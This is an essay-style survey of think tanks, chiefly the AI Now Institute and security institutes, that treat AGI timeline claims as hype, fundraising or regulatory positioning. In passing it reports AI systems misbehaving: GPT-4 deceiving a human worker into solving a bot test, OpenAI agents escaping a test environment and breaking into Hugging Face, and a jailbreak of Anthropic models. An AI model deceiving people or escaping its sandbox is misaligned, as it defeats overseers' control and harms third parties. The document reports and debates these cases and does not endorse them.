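# Think tanks that treat AGI timeline claims as hype or industry marketing

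## AGI, timelines and the three charges of hype

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind are all trying to build it, and their executives have said for years that it is a few years away or less. In 2026 some began to say that it had arrived. These timeline claims matter to governments because a ministry that expects AGI within three years has reason to spend and legislate differently from one that expects it in thirty.

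Some policy organizations say governments should not plan around claims that AGI is near. They call these claims hype that helps AI companies raise money, support their valuations or get the rules they want. Other organizations have "short timelines", meaning they think AGI is likely within a few years, and they want governments to prepare for it.

### What counts as AGI

The AI Now Institute, a New York policy research group and one of the sharpest critics of AGI talk, dates the term to 1997. Most AI at the time consisted of expert systems, which applied fixed rules within one narrow domain, and the word "general" distinguished AGI from them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes the people who embraced the term as a small, stubborn community whom colleagues considered cranks.

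The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered at the time. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems have to run largely on their own and do better than people, not just as well, at most work that somebody would pay for. It is unclear whether this includes manual work. If plumbing and nursing count, AGI would require very good robots, so it could come years earlier if only computer work counts. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, systems "generally smarter than humans", which leaves out autonomy and the economy.

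Journalists tend to use yet another definition. Newsio's *AGI, or human-level AI, is 'not a super useful term'* (2025), a reprint of a CNBC article, defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. This is easier to meet than the OpenAI charter's definition in one respect, since matching people is enough, and harder in another, since "any" allows no exceptions. A system that did nine tenths of all paid work better than the people now doing it but couldn't follow a joke could count as AGI under the charter but not under CNBC's definition.

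Musser distinguishes between two scales that these definitions mix, the range of a system's abilities and how good it is at each of them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn from text by predicting the next word) were clumsy but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford emphasized range, and declared in 2023 that AGI was already here because the models of the day could do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, cares about how a system learns. Bach wants a machine that reads far less than a person and reasons much better, and sees no such machine today.

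Depending on which of these definitions one uses, AGI arrived by 2023, is arriving about now, or is still some way off. People can give different dates while agreeing about what any particular machine can do, so a date without a definition is close to meaningless.

Superintelligence is a further term, used for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. The border between AGI and superintelligence has also moved. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says 'we know how to build AGI'*, an article from January 2025, pointed out that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was now describing superintelligence much as the company had once described AGI. If "superintelligence" takes over that meaning, "AGI" comes to mean something easier to achieve.

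### What the executives have said

The best-known claims from 2024 to the autumn of 2026 are these:

- April 2024: Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that AI would be smarter than any human around the end of 2025. *Ars Technica* carried the remark, which the AI Now Institute cites.
- December 2024: Altman guessed at a *New York Times* conference that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and would "matter much less", as Heath reported for *The Verge*.
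- January 2025: Altman wrote on a personal blog that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", a line that Fortune (2025) reported alongside rumours of a secret breakthrough.
- March 2025: Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CNBC that AI able to match humans at any task was five to ten years away. By the same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was on record that the milestone "could come as early as 2026", according to Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*.
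- September 2025: Altman told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that it would be very surprising if, by 2030, there were no models able to do things that people cannot, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- July 2026: Altman said that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans, had arrived. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, also reported an expert's objection that the latest evidence, a break-in by OpenAI's own models at the AI company Hugging Face, did not prove it.
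- September 3, 2026: Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the press briefing for the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported.

The executives disagree with one another more than their critics tend to acknowledge. Musk's estimate was about twenty months, and Hassabis's was up to ten years. The AI Now Institute overstated the case in 2025 when it wrote that the companies "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away". None of the claims from 2024 and early 2025 in this list is that bold. The executives were also predicting different things. "Smarter than any human" is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, while Altman mentioned neither in his 2030 prediction.

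Altman has also gone back and forth on the term AGI. In August 2025, seven months after the confident blog post, he told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term". Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, took this as a sign of a wider change of mood. The newsletter Enlightened Spectator quotes Altman telling Bloomberg that OpenAI has a five-level scale of progress and that some people would call each level AGI. In April 2026 Altman published new company principles, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that they emphasized AGI less than the 2018 charter did. Astra and the "AGI era" followed less than five months later.

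Reporters disagreed about how much OpenAI claimed in September. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company thought Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, and linked this to the charter's definition. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI and that Brockman was giving a personal opinion. Fried's account is closer to Horne's, with Brockman believing that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaving users to decide. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the phrase with some glee and concludes that AGI is now a marketing term. That seems a fair reading of the briefing, since it is hard to think of an observation that would have counted against Brockman's claim, whereas Musk's had a deadline and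 could fail.

### The organizations

Think tanks study policy problems and try to bring their answers to policymakers by publishing reports, briefing officials, testifying to legislators and often sending staff into government. The think tanks involved in the AGI dispute do rather different jobs, and it helps to know which job a given critic or planner is doing.

Research institutes, many of them at universities, publish studies and answer mainly to other scholars. One example is the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme at Cambridge. Advocacy groups campaign for a position, as the Future of Life Institute did when it organized the 2023 open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause. Security institutes such as RAND, which began as a US military research project in the 1940s, study AI as a matter of defence and rivalry between states. They are distinct from government bodies with names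 like "AI Security Institute", which test models. Forecasting groups estimate when particular capabilities will arrive, ideally giving probabilities so that others can later check their accuracy.

The categories overlap. The AI Now Institute, for example, does research and also campaigns against the concentration of power in large technology companies. Still, an organization's type affects what its scepticism means. A security institute can reject AGI as a basis for strategy without having an opinion on when AGI might arrive, but a forecasting group has to have one.

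### Fundraising, valuation and regulatory positioning

"Hype" covers three accusations about what timeline claims are for.

The fundraising charge is that companies use the prospect of AGI to bring in new money. The AI Now Institute calls this prospect central to the firms' pitch to investors. Futurism argued that Altman's January 2025 post perfectly fitted OpenAI's business proposition that it can deliver if only it gets more money and computing power. Barfield notes that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into hardware and energy.

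The valuation charge concerns money that investors have already put in. A company's price depends on what buyers expect it to earn later, so a belief that AGI is near can support a price that present revenue could not. The claim is aimed at the market as a whole and has to be renewed for as long as the price depends on it. The AI Now Institute describes AGI talk as having a "market-preserving function" because it keeps investment flowing into building AI with ever more data and computing power, an approach that favours the few companies able to afford it. As an example of the sales pitch, it cites a *Wall Street Journal* report on Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, which was worth $30 billion within about a year of his leaving OpenAI.

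Regulatory positioning is the most complicated accusation because it has two opposing versions. In one, executives talk up the dangers of AGI so that governments write strict rules that large firms can meet and small rivals cannot. This would be regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the firms they govern. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, gave Barfield a caricature of this attitude: the technology is so dangerous that only I can operate it, so you depend on me. In the other version, executives present AGI as inevitable and as a race against China so that governments hold back from regulating and help with permits, power and money. The AI Now Institute mostly makes this second argument. It adds that people who warn of human extinction also help the industry by portraying AI as all-powerful. Criticism that inflates a technology by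 taking its makers' claims at face value is called criti-hype.

Events in September 2026 fit neither version neatly. Brockman pointed to the US government's review of new models, but Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the review is voluntary and explicitly carries no power of approval, and that the European Union has no check before release. OpenAI could therefore announce the AGI era without needing government approval to sell the model.

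### Four questions inside one word

A critic who calls a timeline claim hype may mean that it is false, that the speaker does not believe it, that the speaker gains from it, or that it leads governments into bad decisions. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.

Of the three charges, gain is the easiest to show but proves the least. A company that says it is close to AGI will find investors more willing. But nearly everything Altman says serves OpenAI's interests in some way. When he raised expectations in January 2025, Futurism interpreted it as a pitch for money. He had lowered them a month earlier, and the same January article that noticed the shift in definitions suggested that this might also suit OpenAI, because of its contract with Microsoft. If raising and lowering expectations are both self-serving, self-interest can't distinguish the honest statements from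 the others.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the Cambridge programme, offered Barfield an explanation of executives' claims that doesn't assume dishonesty. People who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to go and work for the companies that use them. If that is right, most executives probably mean what they say, but this doesn't make them better forecasters, because people who took the job as optimists will agree with one another whatever the facts turn out to be. Universities are presumably affected too, since doubters had less reason to leave them. The sceptics' favourite statistic therefore calls for some caution. It comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76 percent of nearly five hundred researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question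 was also narrower than people who cite it tend to suggest, since it left open whether and when new methods might produce AGI.

A claim can benefit its speaker financially and still be sincere and correct, as a case from OpenAI's history shows. The company finished training GPT-4 around August 2022 and released it the following March. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that staff were sure from their first conversations with the model that it would change the world, if not at once then over the next few years. Anyone at OpenAI who told an investor this that autumn would have been making a claim worth a great deal to the company. They would also have believed it, and they would have been largely right, given that ChatGPT has a billion users by Brockman's count.

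This is Brockman's own recollection, from an interview in the week of a product launch, so it calls for some caution. But in the same answer Brockman admits to not expecting the first ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model, to catch on, and says OpenAI had been paying some 200 people to test it. Someone inventing a record of foresight would probably have left that out. Brockman's interest also predates any profit from it, going back to a reading group on the future of AI at Stripe, the payments company where Brockman worked before OpenAI existed. None of this shows that the later claims about AGI are true, only that we can't conclude they are false because the people making them profit.

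A claim about AGI can mislead policy even if it is true. The AI Now Institute complains that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to ignore what existing systems already do to people, and that complaint would stand even if AGI arrived next year. A wrong forecast, on the other hand, may do little damage if officials treat it as a scenario to prepare for and not as a certainty. Ó hÉigeartaigh defends short timelines on roughly these terms, arguing that governments would put time into planning if there were some chance that aliens would land by 2030 or that another giant pandemic would start, and that AGI would be a bigger event than either. Kersting grants that the fears are understandable but worries far more about discrimination by the systems already in use. The two disagree partly about the odds and partly about whether officials can prepare for AGI without neglecting everything else.

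## AI Now and its allies: AGI as a source of corporate power

Kersting's worry that AGI distracts officials from present harms is part of a larger argument about power. The AI Now Institute made the fullest version of that argument in June 2025, in a chapter of its report *Artificial Power*. The chapter argues that belief in AGI helps a few large technology companies keep their power. Its argument concerns what investors, officials and the public do once they believe AGI is coming, so it doesn't depend on whether Altman or Amodei is sincere.

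### "The argument to end all other arguments"

The term "AGI" is loosely defined, which makes predicted dates hard to compare but, in the AI Now Institute's view, also makes the term useful to companies. Companies such as OpenAI revived it in the 2010s to describe a machine intelligence that would rival and then surpass our own. The journalist Brian Merchant found in a report for AI Now that it later became a centrepiece of their marketing. Each company can define the term to suit itself. Amodei writes of "geniuses in a data center" who will cure diseases, while OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, a test that can be checked but has little to do with intelligence.

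AGI is such a vague and grand goal that its proponents can use it to win arguments they would lose with a more definite one. AI Now calls it "the argument to end all other arguments", and its best example comes from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Data centres use a great deal of power and so add to climate change. Schmidt argues that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change anyway, that AGI has the best chance of solving it, and that we should therefore build more data centres. An opponent would have to show that AGI couldn't solve climate change, which is impossible when nobody has specified what AGI is. AI Now answers that solving climate change requires political will, international cooperation and support for people who lose their homes, and that these, rather than new inventions, are what is missing.

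AI Now complains that people selling earlier technical fixes at least had to explain how the product would solve the problem, while AGI is promised as a solution with no such explanation. In March 2025, while Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was cutting federal agencies, the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, and described a general feeling that government would have to be taken apart and rebuilt for the age of AGI. AI Now adds that by the same logic there might be no need for federal science funding, though it names nobody who has argued this.

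The sense of inevitability makes the argument even harder to resist, because if another company will build AGI anyway, no single firm is responsible for the result. According to AI Now, the Biden and Trump administrations both chose to help the companies a great deal through investment, executive authority and a willingness not to regulate.

Belief in future AGI gives power now to the particular companies that receive the help and the money. Using ever more data and computing power began to work around 2012, and the few firms that can afford it have gained the most since. In 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection looked like challengers. Two years later, only OpenAI and Anthropic were still on the AI Now Institute's list of key players, and both had giant backers, Microsoft in OpenAI's case and Google and Amazon in Anthropic's. The rest of the list consisted of Meta, xAI, and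 Google and Microsoft themselves. Disappointments needn't stop investors from funding these companies, because the companies can change what counts as success.

The AI Now Institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Reagan administration pushed in the 1980s, as a precedent. Its supporters promised general advances in AI, new military capabilities and business opportunities, and they feared that Japan would dominate the field. The government spent a billion dollars, and the programme did not meet even its own goals. The politics clearly resemble today's, with China in place of Japan.

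AI Now also draws a less convincing technical lesson from the episode, that progress then, as now, depended on scaling up computing power and data and not on new science. But elsewhere *Artificial Power* says that scaling has produced substantial gains since 2012, and its AGI chapter says that the field dropped the expert systems of the earlier period for techniques that worked better. The 1980s are therefore good evidence that fear of a foreign rival can persuade a government to fund a bad bet, but weak evidence that the present bet is a bad one.

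### Warnings as advertisement

AI Now argues that warnings of extinction help the industry in more ways than by making AI look all-powerful. They give officials who believe them a reason to keep AI from China, and the institute sees this reasoning behind ever tighter export controls. The attention may also attract users, which the institute calls a Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph made it famous. Finally, the warnings narrow the debate to whether to speed up or slow down, leaving out who owns the systems and who has to live with them.

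The general idea is older than ChatGPT. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in a February 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, which was the subject of the podcast that accompanies Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. The essay argues that some critics of technology, including social media and genetics as well as AI, turn a promised miracle into a promised catastrophe and so need the hype as much as salespeople do. A 2024 essay by Vinsel, summarized in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, complains that progressive academics publicly deplore the harms of technology but study the latest "emerging" invention, which hardly anyone uses yet and which therefore can't be causing those harms.

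The historian Yuval Noah Harari tells how GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving an online test meant to keep bots out. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that his version closely follows OpenAI's own system card, a document describing a model's training, failures and safety breaches. The card leaves out the prompts and interventions people used to steer the model. The magazine suggests that companies make their products sound scary because it is better advertising than any they could buy, but that is a guess about motive. OpenAI published the card voluntarily, and a company that published no such stories would be accused of hiding its failures.

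Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, extend the argument from markets to politics in *The Myth of AGI* (2025), written for a series that Tech Policy Press ran with the research institute Data & Society. They argue that talk of AGI makes a program that is only good at predicting words seem suited to very different work. They cite California governor Gavin Newsom, who suggested using AI against traffic jams and homelessness, and Hassabis, who suggested that AI scientists could eliminate all diseases in five to ten years.

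Hanna and Bender's more serious charge is that AGI is a cover for abandoning the social contract. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to "crash wages" while making goods almost free. Altman imagines everyone owning a slice of access to AGI, a "universal basic compute" modelled on universal basic income. In both visions most people would live on what the owners of the machines make available, and neither man explains in these remarks what would oblige the owners to be generous. Hanna and Bender also see AGI talk influencing policy. They mention Stargate, the data centre venture that President Trump announced in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives had just passed. The Senate later removed the ban.

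AI Now and its allies are less persuasive when they treat hope and fear about AGI as two versions of one faith. They pair Ray Kurzweil, a futurist at Google who expects limitless abundance, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a superintelligence to wipe us out. But Yudkowsky wants governments to ban the training of large models and to be willing to bomb data centres that defy the ban. AI Now's argument is about effects rather than motives, so a sincere opponent could in principle still help the industry. Even so, a campaign to shut the industry down is an unlikely way to promote it.

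### Who counts as an expert

The AI Now Institute also asks who loses power as a result. Nurses have demanded a say in how hospitals use AI in patient care, and parents have fought facial recognition in their children's classrooms. When they were included in decisions, their role was often a token one. Talk of AGI makes their position worse, because if a machine will soon do everything, the people who build it start to look like experts on everything. Forecasts about the future of work describe workers as people who will undergo a great transformation or be harmed by it, and seldom as people who know how their own jobs could change.

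As evidence, the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* cites a *Nature* paper in which researchers claimed to have discovered more than forty new materials with an autonomous, AI-driven laboratory. Two materials chemists soon criticized the paper for overlooking systematic errors. The institute also describes the same displacement in higher education and agriculture, and mentions New York's MyCity project, on which the city spent millions of dollars without getting the promised benefits.

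These cases show that outsiders catch mistakes that developers miss, but that may not always be so, since a better system might make fewer mistakes than the chemists do. The nurses' claim also rests on the fact that they have to work with the system and their patients have to live with its decisions. That would give both a right to be heard even if the system were excellent.

### Mythos and the problem of checking

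In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that closely fitted AI Now's argument. According to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026), the company said that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) across nearly all major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic therefore delayed the public release and gave more than forty organizations, including Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, early access so that they could repair their software first.

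Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, was unconvinced. According to the AI Now Institute's digest of its press coverage, Khlaaf told *The Observer* that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate, meaning how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. In *The Guardian*, Khlaaf called the news "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business" and noted that restricting the release of a model Anthropic said was dangerous also stopped independent experts from evaluating the claims. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender telling the BBC that the announcement was "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

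Sceptics outside the think tanks also doubted the claims about Mythos at the time. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport accepted that language models had created significant security problems but saw no evidence yet that Mythos had changed the situation much. He quoted the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who said that nobody needed Mythos to find the vulnerabilities it had found. Their objection differed from Khlaaf's because they accepted that the flaws were real and questioned only whether the model was special.

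Khlaaf was right about the missing figures, which Anthropic could have published without releasing the model. But the claims could be partly checked, because dozens of organizations had the model and their engineers would presumably have noticed if the flaws were imaginary. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, describing it as "Mythos-class" with extra guardrails. Outsiders still couldn't test everything, because Fable switched to another model when a request looked dangerous. Techdirt's Mike Masnick had heard from people in the industry that Mythos was good and useful but not magical, and he thought the truth probably lay somewhere between the greatest marketing hype ever and an appropriate level of caution.

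Shortly afterwards, the Trump administration put export controls on both new models after a jailbreak (a way around the guardrails), and Anthropic had to shut off access for some weeks. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) traces the path from a 19,000-word warning essay to this shutdown about six months later. The shutdown complicates the claim that the warnings were marketing, since the government's controls took the product off the market.

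Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, complained that big companies got a warning and time to prepare while workers and watchdogs were left out. Their complaint doesn't depend on doubting Anthropic's claims about the model. If those claims were true, the argument about corporate power is stronger, because a private firm decided who would be able to defend themselves first.

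### The extinction warnings of September 2026

By then the debate had a real incident to consider. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. In interviews that the AI Now Institute lists, Khlaaf argued that headlines about machines going rogue were misleading. The test environment wasn't really sealed, because it let the models reach a service for downloading software, and OpenAI had given them "a task with poor parameters". In September Khlaaf added that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the agents well before they reached the company's data. People who fear losing control of AI can accept all of this, since they have long worried that a capable system could do harm because someone specified its task badly. Khlaaf thinks established engineering can deal with the problem, while the people who fear losing control think much of the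 method has yet to be invented.

Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) recounts that he accused both companies of "racing straight to superintelligence" and cited a more than 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. Amodei agreed with much of this and on September 12 called for the industry to slow down. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the call. Fortune (2026) judged it perhaps the first AI warning to break into the mainstream, and gave the Hugging Face break-in as one reason.

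AI Now's staff responded throughout the autumn. In statements collected by the institute, co-director Amba Kak said that doomsday warnings let companies present themselves as the only ones able to solve problems they had created. The other co-director, Sarah Myers West, said that executives were cutting investment in baseline security while issuing the warnings. Boyan Milanov, a senior research scientist, argued that AI doomerism is not based on any scientific work and that the industry's calls for regulation are attempts to set its own standards. Timnit Gebru, who founded Hanna's institute, made a similar argument in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), calling the companies' position "a ploy for regulatory capture".

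Khlaaf objected to the method, telling CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable or they come to resemble religious ones. In *WIRED* in November, according to the AI Now Institute's summary, Khlaaf distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims of extinction and pointed to the established field of risk assessment, which has its own standards and techniques.

Human extinction can't be tested experimentally, so a strict demand for falsifiability would rule the subject out. Engineers can still estimate the chance of a meltdown at a reactor that has never had one by listing the failures that would have to come first and working out how likely each is. Khlaaf can be read as asking the researchers worried about extinction for a similar chain of steps, and they haven't provided one that yields 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, called the figure "not an unreasonable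 estimate" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one.

The claim that such warnings are advertisements is harder to defend. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes two Anthropic employees. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and turn out safe, now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon. Christiano was about to join OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, and senior employees probably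 own more shares than junior ones, so none of these people is disinterested. But a firm trying to impress customers would hardly have its staff announce that it doesn't know how to make its future product safe.

The charge of distraction also looks weaker than it did in 2025. In an earlier interview in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf said that Anthropic had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on current harms. That may be a fair criticism of one company's safety policy, but the public seems able to worry about both. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. In the same week as the remark about doomsday warnings, Kak said that the uproar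 had opened a "really important policy opportunity". If so, talk of extinction had drawn attention to AI Now's own issues.

### What survives if AGI is near

If AGI arrived in 2028, some of AI Now's case would fail. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that the mythology of AGI masks the shallowness of today's models, and it sided with scholars who say that AI can't create anything and can only reflect, compress and remix what people have made. That view of AI's limits already looks doubtful, because a model that finds a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's makers have missed, is doing more than repeating what it has read. The Strategic Computing precedent would also lose its force, because it is an example of failure. So would much of the charge of criti-hype, because the AI developers' claims that critics repeat would be accurate.

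Schmidt's argument about the climate would be only slightly stronger. A very capable machine might design better batteries, but governments would still have to agree to use them. The argument from expertise would still partly hold. Nurses might no longer know more than the system, but they would still have a claim to a say in how a hospital uses it.

The argument about concentrated power doesn't depend on AGI being far off. The AI Now Institute says that its case against the industry's path holds "whether or not the technology even works well", because the power lies in deployment and ownership. A bank, an employer or an immigration agency that uses a poor system to judge people still makes the final decision, and those people may be unable to appeal or find out how they were judged. If the systems become very good, the danger is instead that a few firms would own a substitute for a large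 part of human labour, and workers would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. AI Now says briefly that achieving AGI would concentrate power further, and this was still its theme at the People's AI Assembly, which it co-hosted in New York in October 2026.

Someone who expects AGI within two years has more reason than a sceptic to worry about who owns it. AI Now makes this harder to see by pairing its argument about ownership with claims that the models perform badly. A reader who has just watched a model do something impressive may reject both.

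### The cost of dismissing the warning

Samrat X and Sharma describe three camps in the September debate: people who think AI may kill us all, people who think the executives are out to fool us, and people who don't know. They propose a fourth, for people who believe that the executives may be trying to fool us and that AI may kill us anyway. They argue that the two beliefs are compatible, and that dismissing the danger because the people warning of it are self-serving could be catastrophic. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Nobody would dismiss that warning because the safety department wanted a bigger budget.

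The comparison with aircraft helps the worried side only if the one-in-ten estimate is meaningful. Aircraft engineers get such numbers from tests and accident records, while Coxon's is a judgement. AI Now's allies also object that if the stakes are large enough, even a tiny probability can outweigh every other concern. The Berlin organization AlgorithmWatch describes how the possibility of extinction "dwarfs the significance of all other problems" in the reasoning of those who want to prevent it, which leaves no room to weigh a data centre's emissions or a wrongful denial of benefits. Hopes for AGI can be used to override other concerns in the same way. This is a good reason not to let extinction settle every question, but the risk still deserves some weight.

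Much of what AI Now wants would be worth doing on either view. In September 2026 Khlaaf argued in *Nature*, according to the AI Now Institute's digest, that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as aviation and banking do. Someone who accepted Coxon's 10 percent would want at least that. Being wrong about the danger matters more for measures that make sense mainly if it is real and close, above all deliberately slowing development of the most capable models. When the heads of the leading companies said in September that they were willing to slow down, AI Now's staff had reason to ask who would write the terms. But if Coxon is even roughly right, governments would do better to hold the companies to the offer, on terms the companies don't control, than to reject it because of who made it.

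## Security and foreign policy institutes: AGI as the wrong basis for strategy

AI Now is mainly concerned with who gains from belief in AGI, while analysts at security and foreign policy institutes think that officials who plan around AGI will spend money and attention on the wrong things. Most of these analysts want the United States to stay competitive with China and expect AI to matter a great deal in that contest.

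These analysts make one or more of three claims, often without distinguishing between them. The first is that AGI is far off or may never come. The second is that nobody has defined it well enough for a government to aim at it. The third is that racing towards it would be a poor strategy even if it were near, because countries gain wealth and military power by using AI widely, not by having the best model first. If AGI arrived next year, the first claim would be wrong, but the third could still be right.

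### Uncertain assumptions, certain costs

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy institute in Washington, published an early version of the argument in September 2023. World leaders had just started to talk about superintelligence. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had raised it after meeting the heads of AI companies, and it had come up at the UN Security Council. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, replied that people who expected it soon were making several questionable assumptions:

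- Progress will continue as companies add data and computing power. O'Shaughnessy answered that machine learning has a history of short-lived trends, and that this one already seemed to need new technical breakthroughs.
- Companies will be able to keep paying for it. Good text might run out, costs were rising, and investors might lose their enthusiasm.
- Systems that reproduce statistical patterns can become reliable. The models of 2023 made up basic facts and coped badly with unfamiliar events, and many computer scientists thought that only a new kind of machine learning would fix this.
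- Brilliance at some tasks leads on to general intelligence. O'Shaughnessy's counterexample was the self-driving car, which had taken huge investments without paying off.

The assumption about money has held up so far. O'Shaughnessy was writing when companies were putting hundreds of millions of extra dollars into training. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the defence think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts the leading American companies' projected spending on AI infrastructure for 2026 at more than $700 billion.

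O'Shaughnessy treated the arrival of superintelligence as an open question, like whether China will invade Taiwan, which nobody can prove or disprove in advance. He added that officials are much worse placed to judge claims about AI because the media and investors reward hype. The comparison arguably does more to support those who want to prepare for superintelligence, since the United States spends a great deal on preparing for an invasion of Taiwan that may never happen.

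He advised asking whether worry about superintelligence was diverting resources, justifying very costly policies or shutting people out of the debate. His example of diversion was the voluntary commitments that the White House had just negotiated with AI companies. They covered only models more powerful than any that existed then, so they largely exempted products already on the market. He also feared that belief in imminent superintelligence would push Washington to limit China's access to chips more harshly than the benefits could justify. And once officials treat AI as a matter of national security, decisions move to places like the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups are not represented.

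*The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is blunter. It calls the fear of AGI going rogue an obsession with science fiction that leads policymakers to ignore slow, accumulating harms. The White House commitments support this claim better than the general complaint about attention does, because their focus on future models visibly left out present ones. The problems O'Shaughnessy raises could all arise even if superintelligence were close. But his conclusion that leaders should concentrate on the familiar problems depended on superintelligence being speculative, and he allowed that new evidence might change that.

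### A race without a finish line

The complaint about definitions is central to The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary also published on CNAS's site. It praises the White House's AI Action Plan for leaving out AGI, which it calls an arbitrary term that might interest industry insiders but has no bearing on how the country should develop and use AI. It argues that the country lacks evidence-based plans for deployment and adoption.

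The author also makes the most direct accusation of hype to come from a security institute. The argument is that announcements from the labs make AGI seem imminent, and Amodei's prediction that entry-level jobs will soon shrink dramatically frightens students and parents. Teachers then feel pressure to bring in AI tools so that nobody falls behind, which means "more users, more data, and more revenue for the labs". This is a plausible account of how alarm could sell software, though figures on how many schools bought AI tools for that reason would strengthen it. A bigger problem is that the author's alternative, a national adoption strategy, would also bring the labs users, data and revenue if it succeeded, probably far more of them, so any objection to talk of AGI based on the labs' gain would apply to that strategy too.

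*The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, an essay by two analysts published in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2025, argues that if researchers can't agree on what AGI is, a policy of getting there first makes little sense, because nobody knows what would count as getting there. It responds to a 2024 proposal from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China. The comparison shows the problem with the idea, since the Manhattan Project's scientists could tell whether a bomb had gone off, whereas reporters who covered the launch of GPT-6 Astra couldn't agree on whether OpenAI was claiming to have built AGI.

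The objection has less force against preparing for AGI than against racing to it. A government doesn't have to define AGI to plan for a model that can break into a bank's network, but it does have to know which abilities worry it and how to test for them. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report on competition between the United States and China, recommends that Washington track the inputs to AGI and "key performance thresholds" for the most advanced systems.

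### Adoption first

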